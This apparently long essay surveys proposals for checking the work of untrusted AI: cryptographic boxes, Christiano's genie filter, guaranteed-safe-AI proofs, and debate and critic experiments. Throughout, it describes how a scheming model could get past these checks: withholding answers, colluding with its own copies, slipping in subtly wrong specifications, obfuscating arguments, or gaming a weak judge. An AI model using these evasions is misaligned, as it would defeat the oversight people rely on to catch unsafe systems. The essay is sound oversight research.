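Christiano's first post of December 2010, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, applies the same arrangement to a whole AI. The developers ask Hal, a self-improving AI that is probably indifferent to people, for a modified version of itself. Christiano assumed that researchers had already defined a class of "certifiably friendly" AIs, whose friendliness an automatic test could confirm, and he acknowledged that this was optimistic. Hal may submit one program. If it passes, the new AI replaces Hal. If it fails, the developers learn only that Hal could not or would not supply a program that passes. Christiano would run Hal inside an encrypted container so that it could not affect the world in any other way.

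If the test is sound, its result doesn't depend on Hal's motives, because even an indifferent or scheming AI could pass only by handing over a program that had the certified property. After readers objected, Christiano agreed that certifying friendliness is probably incredibly difficult, but he still expected it to be significantly easier than finding a friendly AI.

Yudkowsky thought this situation was very unlikely to arise. For the scheme to be useful, people must be able to build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it designed and built is friendly, yet be unable to build a friendly AI directly. The proof methods he had in mind would preserve the programmers' good intentions while they built an AI and while it then modified itself, perhaps a billion times. These methods assume that the AI starts out fairly simple and that its builders are trustworthy. Neither assumption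 holds for a finished mind from a hostile supplier, so verifying it would take considerably stronger methods.

Christiano replied that people were also very unlikely to build a friendly AI before somebody built a hostile one. If both of them were right, he added, "then we are in trouble". He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to let a superintelligence write the proof. People would need a formal language that could express the claim that a mind is friendly, and in which a superintelligence could find a proof, but they wouldn't need to know how to prove the claim themselves. He admitted that devising such a language might be as hard as the original problem.

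Another commenter, building on a remark of Christiano's, described a more limited certificate. Suppose people have one program that they know is friendly and a list of changes that preserve friendliness. The certificate for a new AI could then be a sequence of these changes that turns the known program into the new one. A checker could verify the sequence regardless of who found it. This partially answers Yudkowsky, since it uses the kind of method he favoured but lets a hostile AI do the searching. Even a starting program too weak to be useful would be enough, because the hostile AI would find the changes needed to turn it into a powerful one. But people would still have to supply the friendly program and a sound list of changes, which would require solving much of the problem themselves.

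### The genie's choice

An AI whose answer must pass a test can still choose among all the answers that would pass. If a thousand drug designs meet a developer's written requirements, a hostile AI would hand over the one whose other effects suit it best. Christiano thought that even a valid mathematical proof might contain a hidden threat, and that a program that correctly predicted the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

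His second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, tries to take this choice away from the genie who wants to destroy civilisation. The genie gives its solution only to a filter, which checks it and reports just "yes" or "no" to people. The genie can't get a yes without a working solution, but it can get a no by withholding one, so Christiano added an incentive. If the answer is no, the owner destroys the genie. If it is yes, the owner releases the genie into another world, where it can't harm people. Christiano assumes that the genie cares about its own fate more than anything else. Each question goes to a new genie.

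Suppose a solution is a string of three bits, and that exactly three strings work: 011, 101 and 110. The people asking don't know this. They first ask for a solution beginning with 0, and the answer is yes, because the genie can submit 011. They then ask for one beginning with 00. There is none, so the answer is no, and the string they are building must begin with 01. Finally they ask for 010, and again the answer is no, which leaves 011. This is the first of the three solutions in dictionary order, and no genie chose it. (The second and third genies are destroyed although they had nothing to submit. This doesn't affect the incentive, since they couldn't have changed the result.)

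Suppose the first genie withholds 011. The answer to the first question is no, so the people conclude that the string must begin with 1. They end up with 101 if the later genies do their best, or 110 if the second genie also withholds its solution. Genies who are willing to be destroyed can therefore steer people to any of the three solutions, so the scheme works only if no genie is willing to be destroyed.

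The simple procedure takes about two questions for each bit of the solution, including the questions needed to find its length. Christiano also sketched a faster version that could extract a proof of length one trillion in about 80 questions. Around 40 of these would find the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. The rest would find how many random extra requirements to add, each met by about half of the possible solutions, to leave only about one solution. The filter would let that solution through. It would be a random solution instead of the first in dictionary order, but the genie still wouldn't have chosen it.

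The discussion below *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* was mostly about whether the incentive would hold. Yudkowsky objected that genies in similar situations could predict each other's choices and act together without communicating. The commenter cousin_it worried that an AI considering many possibilities about the outside world might do very strange things, such as conspiring with other AIs. Christiano at first replied that no genie could gain from such a plan, because nothing the others did later would make up for its own destruction. About two years later, Wei Dai asked whether the genies might commit to cooperating before they knew which of them would lose by it. Christiano answered that he had learned much since writing the post and that the scheme didn't work. It needed a guarantee of how a very capable agent would respond to a reward and a threat, which he had no way to prove.

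This failure affects only which solution is chosen. The output string has still passed the filter, so a developer who asks for a proof of a theorem gets a valid proof. But Christiano noted that even with perfect incentives, people could be in trouble if a typical solution is harmful. If almost every cancer cure that meets the stated requirements would also wipe out humanity, the first one in dictionary order probably would too.

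### How far can people trust the checker?

Some readers of the genie post doubted that any filter could withstand a superintelligence. One argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a filter able to handle mathematics must meet some inputs it can't deal with. Others replied that he had confused finding proofs with checking them. Some statements have no proof in a given system, and a program looking for one may search forever. But a checker only has to go through a finite list of steps, and it can reject any list with a gap.

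A similar objection comes from computability theory. No general method can decide whether any given program will do harm, and some researchers have concluded that nobody could show a superintelligence to be safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, answers that people can still reason about particular programs. Its example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. A developer dealing with a distrusted AI can refuse every program that comes without a valid proof of safety. This will exclude some safe programs, but the developer doesn't need all of them.

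Ordinary bugs are a more practical worry. One commenter estimated that very good code contains about one error in 10,000 lines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says a simple checker would take a few hundred lines. At the commenter's rate, a 300-line checker would have about a 3 per cent chance of containing an error, which is worrying if a superintelligence is looking for one. Dalrymple had earlier proposed verifying the checker too. His *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) argues that this doesn't require an endless series of checkers, because people can verify one by hand with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. So the checker is probably the easiest part of the arrangement to trust.

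### What should the proof establish?

A proof can show only that a design meets a given specification. Necula could state his policy exactly because "reads only permitted memory" has a precise meaning inside a computer, but friendliness has no agreed formal statement. A reader of Barstad's *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* pointed out that finding the right specification is one of the biggest difficulties even in ordinary verification, and that it seemed harder to leave to an unfriendly AI than the proof. The check would catch a false proof, but the AI could supply a subtly wrong specification and then correctly prove that its design satisfies it.

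Dalrymple and colleagues show that even a requirement much narrower than friendliness, that a chatbot never give harmful advice, is hard to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it and the world they live in, so defining harmful advice by its results requires a detailed model of both. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

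A developer might settle for something easier to measure, such as the number of users who later report an injury. But a chatbot could lower this number by persuading injured users not to report anything. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that normally works well tends to stop working when somebody makes it a target. The problem is especially serious when the supplier is under suspicion, because a scheming AI has every reason to look for gaps in the specification that an honest engineer may never come across.

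Researchers have tried to avoid writing specifications by having a system learn them from people's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues object that several sets of preferences usually fit the same choices, and that even unlimited data of the same kind is often not enough to tell them apart. The learned specifications are also typically hard for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful that AI can help people write specifications by suggesting candidates, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates conflict.

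Disputed cases are probably the safest of these to accept from a distrusted AI, because people can decide which verdict they prefer regardless of who found the case. But the AI can selectively withhold cases. If it reports no more problems with a specification, that is weak evidence that there are none, just as a model's failure to report its own faults is weak evidence that it has none.

### Asking for something smaller

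One reply to the specification problem is to ask the AI for something smaller than a whole mind. A commenter on Christiano's first post suggested giving the superintelligence only the parts of the problem whose answers people can securely check. Barstad's series develops this idea into a strategy. He thinks that some answers are harder for an AI to fake than others, and that a proof of a mathematical conjecture is among the hardest. He therefore argues that developers should begin by requesting answers of that kind and use them to check the answers to more ambitious requests.

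Barstad would often ask the AI for a program that produces answers, which he calls a solution-generator, instead of asking for the answers themselves. For example, someone who wants to know how a physical process will turn out could ask for a program that simulates such processes. The program should be narrow and made of separate parts, so that people can inspect it far more easily than they could inspect the AI. They can also test it against the results of past experiments. A separate copy of the AI, which doesn't know about the simulator, answers the original question directly, and the developers check whether its answer matches the simulator's. Barstad would also have other AI systems, and people where possible, write the same parts of the program independently.

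A simulator needs a far simpler specification than a friendly mind, and old experiments provide a test that the AI did not design. But agreement between copies of one model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copies share the same faults, and copies of a scheming model might give matching false answers without communicating, as Yudkowsky thought the genies could. Comparing systems with different designs, as Barstad also suggests, would help more. The reader who raised the specification problem thought that safeguards like these could give only a probability of safety, because a superintelligence might always see a flaw that people had missed, but he still thought it worthwhile to combine many of them.

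It is less clear how to get from checked parts to a checked AI. To prove a whole system safe by checking its parts, somebody has to state what each part must do for the others, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that not every component of an AI system has a formal specification. Barstad didn't claim to have a complete plan for this.

### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Another reply keeps the large ambition but changes what the proof is about. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe and a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, instead of everything people value. This would give people time to work on the harder question of what they want in the long run. A very capable AI would search for a plan and for a proof that the plan meets the specification. People would check the specification and the scientific concepts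 in it, without having to understand the plan. He expects these to be vastly simpler than the plan, just as the requirements for a machine are simpler than its blueprints.

The task needs limits, because an AI that earns credit for every increase in the chance of success can always raise that chance a little by gaining more power. Dalrymple would stop giving credit once the probability of success reaches a reasonable level, such as 98 per cent. He would also penalise plans that make the world very different from how it would have been without powerful AI, and build in a timer that shuts the system down.

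*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* generalises this approach to a family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI satisfies the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. This guarantee doesn't depend on how developers built the AI or whether people understand its internals, so it is suitable for a distrusted AI. But if the guarantee covers only a plan, the plan may pass whatever the AI's values are. The developers can then use the plan, but they still don't know whether the AI is friendly.

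Dalrymple and colleagues give examples that differ greatly in how close they are to a formal statement. Two of them are:

| | Translating a program into another language | Diagnosing disease |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks listed kinds of security flaw | Diagnose precisely, explain the causes and recommend effective treatment |
| World model | Limits on the inputs and on what an attacker can do | The human body and outside causes of disease |

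In the first example, researchers had proved some simple translations correct by 2024, but not the general case. The second specification is more a description of a good doctor than something a computer could check.

The world model may be wrong, and the guarantee has to allow for that. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Then the chance that the system really is safe for all n steps is at least

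(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, a proof covering 1,000 steps gives a chance of safety of at least about 90 per cent. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this minimum falls to about 37 per cent, although the proof is just as valid. The value of ε has to come from a source other than the proof.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could make a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand, since an accurate one would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest instead listing a range of things people might do, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This approach is sound, but fewer useful plans will pass as the range gets wider.

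### Is the world model right?

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds complained that this approach moves the problem around without solving it, because somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people asked directly what they are worried about and what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification works on fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even with the rules, he argues, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about the world. He concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the position paper,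 names his essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive published critiques.

The position paper anticipates part of this criticism, arguing that any plan for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to Hatfield-Dodds if people can inspect the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require an accurate model of the world. So if the danger is real, an accurate enough model must be possible. But this model might exist only inside the AI under suspicion, in a form that nobody else can read. If the AI writes it out, people have to judge without a proof whether it has done so faithfully.

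A reader of *A list of core AI safety problems* objected that the number of possible states of the world is far too large to examine one by one, so a verifier has to group them into coarser categories, which loses precision. Dalrymple replied that a limit on the probability of failure can still be correct after such grouping, even if it is too loose to be useful. In that case, he said, the developers don't use the plan, and the result is a flop rather than a runaway AI. He agreed that the hard part is a framework for building world models at several levels of detail, and he wanted others to work on that first.

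Another reader asked about a catastrophe in which AI-generated persuasion leaves people effectively insane. Ruling this out in a specification would mean defining the difference between persuading people of something true and manipulating them, which the reader thought would require an account of human values. Dalrymple answered that the AI would have no reason to manipulate anybody if the world model assumed very little about how people behave and the specification penalised large departures from the normal course of events. This didn't satisfy the reader, because everything the AI does for its task will change the future in countless small ways, and somebody still has to say which changes count. I think this is the most serious objection to specifying only the absence of catastrophe, because some catastrophes are hard to describe without the values that Dalrymple hoped to leave until later.

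### Can AI write the proofs?

The strongest guarantees also require someone to find the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving even simple properties of software takes highly specialised labour, and they would like AI to do most of it. They describe a system with two models. One translates statements from mathematical and computing papers into formal language, and the other tries to prove them. When a proof succeeds and the statement is useful for proving others, both models train on the result. The prover would know little beyond mathematics and computing, which they argue would limit the danger of using it. In 2024 the parts existed only as early demonstrations, though Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for a full version within years.

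AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs since 2024, so the scarcity of human experts is less of an obstacle. But a developer who wants a proof that an AI will behave well outside the computer first needs a specification and a world model, and a better prover can't make either of them correct. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where people can usually state a theorem exactly before anyone proves it.

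Proofs about the AI itself are also hard because today's systems are trained neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a vast number of learned numbers instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Dalrymple and colleagues mention two ways round this. One is to verify a simplified version of the network, which has to be faithful to the original. The other is to replace the network, or its most important parts, with ordinary software that does the same job. An AI might write this software from scratch, or researchers might extract it from the network with interpretability tools.

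For now, the most practical requests are for narrow devices and programs. The position paper suggests a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In both cases people can state most of what they want without first defining human welfare, so an AI that nobody trusts could supply the proof. The AI could still refuse, or pretend it couldn't find a proof. The developers then couldn't tell whether the design was unsafe, the proof was too difficult, or the AI was withholding a proof, but they would at least know not to use the design.

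## Is safety work easier to check than to produce?

Most of what an AI could contribute to its own verification would come without a formal proof. For example, the AI might produce an argument that a training method works, along with the code and the results of a few hundred experiments, and people would have to judge whether the work was good. Bootstrapping therefore depends on people recognising good safety work that they could not have done themselves, at least in the time available.

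Leike thinks safety work is usually easier to check than to produce, because evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. Spectators can see who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. For research, he cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. By his estimate, producing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet the committees agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept it.

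This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees that decided at random would already agree 62.5 per cent of the time. At 77 per cent, each would still reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. The committees were much more consistent on the strongest papers, agreeing 94 per cent of the time to accept those rated highly enough for a special presentation. But two committees with the same blind spot would also agree on a paper they had both misjudged.

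Christiano made a similar claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He thinks checking is much easier than producing in virtually every area of research and development. When a reader asked for examples, he said a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. He also said it is easier to confirm that quantum mechanics explains the known observations than to invent the theory, and easier to test a finished graphics chip than to build one.

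Some of Leike's examples of work that is easier to check than to produce came with conditions. Checking software is easier than writing it if the checker can run the program and gets clear explanations and good tests. A machine-learning paper usually contains too little data to judge it by, so the checker may have to inspect the code or wait for somebody to repeat the experiments. Work from a distrusted AI may not meet these conditions. Leike points out that people can't safely run code that might be malicious, and that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

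Leike also lists everyday cases where checking is harder than producing. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what the label claims without laboratory equipment, so poor products flood the market. Some safety work may be similarly hard to check, since a method for keeping a very capable AI honest might appear to work until somebody builds an AI capable enough to defeat it.

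### Can people judge research they could not do?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the essay Christiano was replying to, Yudkowsky argues that no output of a very capable AI is both something people can check and enough to make the world safe. A powerful enough output would take effect through parts of the world that people understand poorly, so they couldn't foresee its consequences by inspecting it. Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thinks people could check an AI's contributions to alignment research much as they check other research.

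John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the main difference between his views and Christiano's is whether checking is easier than producing. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he assumed checking solutions was generally easy, most of his other views about AI would come to resemble Christiano's. He doesn't, because he thinks the hard part of most expert work is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to. For example, someone who can't program can see that code does its job, but won't think to ask whether other people could understand it or modify it later.

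Wentworth concludes that people who can't do alignment research can't successfully hand it over to an AI, because they wouldn't know what to ask for or notice what was missing from the answer. One reader objected that a chief executive can run a company well without being able to do its most specialised engineering. This is true, but customers complain when the company's products break. A developer may get no such warning about a safety method until it fails on a dangerous model.

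Another reader tried the idea on an early version of ChatGPT. He gave it several paragraphs describing the Alignment Research Center's problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, asked for solutions, and then asked how an unaligned AI might defeat them. The replies were sensible, but he acknowledged that they were not new, and the reader who had brought up chief executives thought they illustrated Wentworth's point. Systems are much better now, so the exchange doesn't show how good their research would be. But a better system's mistakes would also be harder to notice.

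A related objection appears in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier statement of Leike's plan. If developers select the research that looks most promising to reviewers, they also select for research that fools reviewers. Leike's answer to such doubts is that if alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, people working without AI would be in trouble too, because anyone who solved the problem would be unable to convince the others. But reviewers might be fairly good at judging proposals from colleagues who are trying to solve the problem, and much worse at judging proposals from a somewhat superhuman model that is trying to get the highest possible score. Leike also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate.

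Even honest work can contain errors that experts miss for years. Mathematicians generally accepted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the gap. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some flaws deliberately planted in a trained model are infeasible to find by testing it. Later work showed that developers can sometimes remove such flaws without finding them.

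The answer probably depends on the kind of safety work. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. If an AI claims that its new tool detects a certain fault, people can try the tool on models with and without the fault. They have no comparable test for an argument that a training method will still work on models far more capable than any that exist.

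### Setting one AI against another

Christiano accepted that somebody who tried hard enough could make a computer chip that looks useful and isn't. But he thought it would be much easier to recognise a sound argument that the chip is useless than to make the chip. People may therefore be able to judge work they don't understand if a second AI looks for its faults and explains them. This is the idea behind debate, a method of scalable oversight. Scalable oversight means helping people judge AI work that is too hard for them to judge unaided.

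Computational complexity theory makes this idea precise. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, it may be very hard to discover whether a 600-digit number has a 300-digit factor, but anyone given such a factor can check it with one division. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP take far longer to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it.

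*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed that a judge who hears two opponents can settle problems well beyond NP. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts 40 moves, 20 for each player, with 30 legal moves at every turn. A full written proof would need an answer to every sequence of moves the opponent might make, and there are 30²⁰ of these, more than 10²⁹. But if two perfect players play the game, the judge only has to look at the final position, because the first player will win if she can force a win, and otherwise her opponent will stop her.

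Questions of this sort belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In the idealised model of Irving and his co-authors, the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no mistakes about the final step. Under these assumptions, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE after hearing two optimal debaters.

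*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. An AI called Alice submits a large change to a program, and another called Bob reviews it.

1. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
2. Alice goes through the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right.
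3. Bob disputes a single step, where the function calls a software library. He claims that the library doesn't behave as Alice says.
4. Alice cites the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the company's servers run a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

A person can now decide who is right by looking up which version the servers run, without reading the rest of the program. Even if a calculation has a million steps, debaters who halve the disputed part each round reach a single step after about 20 rounds.

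However, debate depends on each debater trying to win. If Alice and Bob are copies of one scheming model, Bob may not point out a flaw that serves their shared objective. Yudkowsky had the same worry about Christiano's genies. Developers can train the two debaters with opposite rewards, but this may not be enough, because a schemer by definition has an objective besides the reward.

### Flaws that neither side can find

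Debate can also fail when Bob is honest and trying to win. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They had no fix for this and thought it might be an important limit on debate, according to BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post.

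Prime numbers illustrate this obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two different 300-digit primes. A fast test shows Bob that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a feasible way to find them. Alice splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false but not which one, so he will probably challenge a true one. Alice then splits that range into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this until the judge tests a single number, finds that it isn't a factor and declares Alice the winner.

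If the judge accepted Bob's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere without seeing the mistake, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long argument with the same claim, including a correct one. Alice may also be unable to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by Brown-Cohen, explains that an AI may reach an answer by a short calculation of its own, while the version that people could follow would be far too long for it to produce.

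Prover-estimator debate gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, and they continue until they reach a claim a person can judge directly. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's next set of probabilities shows that he was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it shows that he was wrong in the other direction. The last round compares his probability with the person's judgement instead. The stakes rise each round.

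In the example, Bob gives each of Alice's ten claims a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't tell which of his estimates to attack. If she picks a true claim, his estimate was off by only a tenth, and after another such round, by only a hundredth. Bob can therefore keep her winnings very small without finding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. Whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob can hold down her average winnings with computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win against any Bob, however powerful, but only on two assumptions. She must be able to answer every smaller question that comes up, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each of its smaller claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

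P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies find this. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument is a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, a single wrong step breaks it, so ρ is 100. Even if each step has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the argument could still be certain to contain exactly one wrong step.

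The protocol can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. It may be a serious drawback for a developer, because the argument for a claim such as "no part of this code contains a backdoor" is naturally a long series of steps that fails if any step fails. They suggest that Alice support such a claim with many overlapping tests, so that her case doesn't depend on any single one.

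The assumptions also have to hold very reliably. Under the training theorem, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if the game settles into a suitable equilibrium and each assumption fails on no more than a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, where d is the number of times she splits a claim. If ρ is 4 and she splits a claim five times, the theorem guarantees 95 per cent correct answers only if each assumption fails on no more than about one question in 410,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and debate might work well in practice under looser conditions.

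The theorem's own history shows how hard checking can be. An earlier preprint, written by specialists who were not trying to deceive anybody, had an error in its main result because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now among the paper's authors.

### Does AI help make people better judges?

OpenAI did the early experiments on critics, AI systems that point out faults in other AI work. In 2022 a model's critiques helped people find about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries than they found unaided. Leike thought this result was surprisingly strong, because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. In a 2024 study, critics also helped people find flaws in code. In both studies, critics sometimes described problems that didn't exist. In the earlier one, larger models were better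 critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

OpenAI also tried to measure how many flaws a model could detect in its own answers but didn't mention when asked to criticise them. The gap was small, which Leike took as a hopeful sign, though he worried that it did not shrink as models grew. These models had no evident reason to hide flaws.

More recent experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. The experimenters assign that answer, so the adviser is usually right only half the time. A developer who reads one AI's argument for its own safety is in much the same position as the person being advised.

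Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either in a debate or as a single adviser. The model could cite sources. Debate raised their accuracy, while a single adviser lowered it slightly overall, and from 63 to 56 per cent among people with mainstream views. In the worst cases, a participant started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and only 49 per cent of these judgements were still right at the end.

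*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with newer debaters. The researchers collected 507 human judgements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, questioned a single copy as their adviser, or took part in one of several group versions. The researchers also repeated the experiment with AI judges that were less capable than the debaters.

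| Experiment | Judges | Help | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| | People | Single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| | People | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| | Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

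Debate helped people in both experiments, and a single adviser did not. But Carro's debate group started below 50 per cent accuracy, the level expected from guessing, and finished less than 8 points above it. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the final accuracy to 65 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the question first did not raise it further. When judges were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate, which happened in only about a quarter of cases, they were right 75 per cent of the time.

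These figures are far below what bootstrapping would require. A judge who is right on 70 per cent of questions can't alone establish that the next AI in the chain is 99 per cent likely to be safe. Some researchers therefore want experiments in which well-trained judges spend much longer on each question, and debate counts as a success only if the judge gets the right answer very reliably.

AI assistance can do the most damage when it is almost right. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal content online had to identify the legal provision that the content broke. They chose correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when the AI assistant was correct. Their accuracy fell substantially when the assistant was wrong, and fell most when its answer was almost right. Their accuracy fell less with an assistant designed to help them weigh the evidence for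 and against an answer than with one that recommended an answer and explained it. A flawed safety argument from a capable AI would probably also be almost right.

### Can weaker AI systems do the judging?

People can't read everything that thousands of research agents write, so developers would like older and better-understood models to do some of the judging. In Carro's experiment, debate significantly helped GPT-5.2, made Gemma much worse, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score, though not by a statistically significant amount. Adding judges did not solve the problem. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer during discussion than an incorrect one, whereas minority judges in panels of different models were more likely to abandon an incorrect answer. This favors mixed panels, especially for safety work, where copies of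 one model might share a value deviation as well as their mistakes.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems. The critic, another copy of the stronger model, decided whether it agreed with each solution. They scored the judge by averaging its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

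The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and recommend that developers test both conditions before relying on a critic. Developers can run these tests on programming problems, where they can find out which solutions are correct, but for much of alignment research they have no known correct answers to test against.

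A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. This suggests that checking may take less work, but the models tested had not been trained to debate. A model that is rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to persuade without being right.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematical problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers had the correct answers, but the judge didn't. When the model trained alone, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When they trained the same model to play both the solver and a critic that gained whatever reward the solver lost, the judge stayed about as accurate as before. The solver's accuracy peaked at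 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when it trained on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The result depended on a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end this way unless developers restrict the players. They tested limits of up to 150 words, which prevented the problem but could keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped with a weaker judge. It made no difference with the standard judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found.

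The same study also tested how well a critic can learn to convey the truth. The researchers gave the critic the correct answers during training and rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when it acted as the judge. An honest AI might therefore know that a piece of safety research is wrong and still fail to convince the people or models checking it.

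Kenton and colleagues also tested a solver instructed to give wrong answers. During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win. They call this a relatively mild test because the solver's bad aim came only from a prompt, and they leave for future work tests of models that learned a bad aim in training.

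## Can an AI supply the tools for looking inside itself?

Critics and debaters can judge a model only by what it writes. An interpretability tool works from the model's activations, the numbers it computes, layer by layer, before it produces each piece of its answer. If a model lies on purpose, it probably represents the truth somewhere in those numbers, and it may have much less control over them than over its words.

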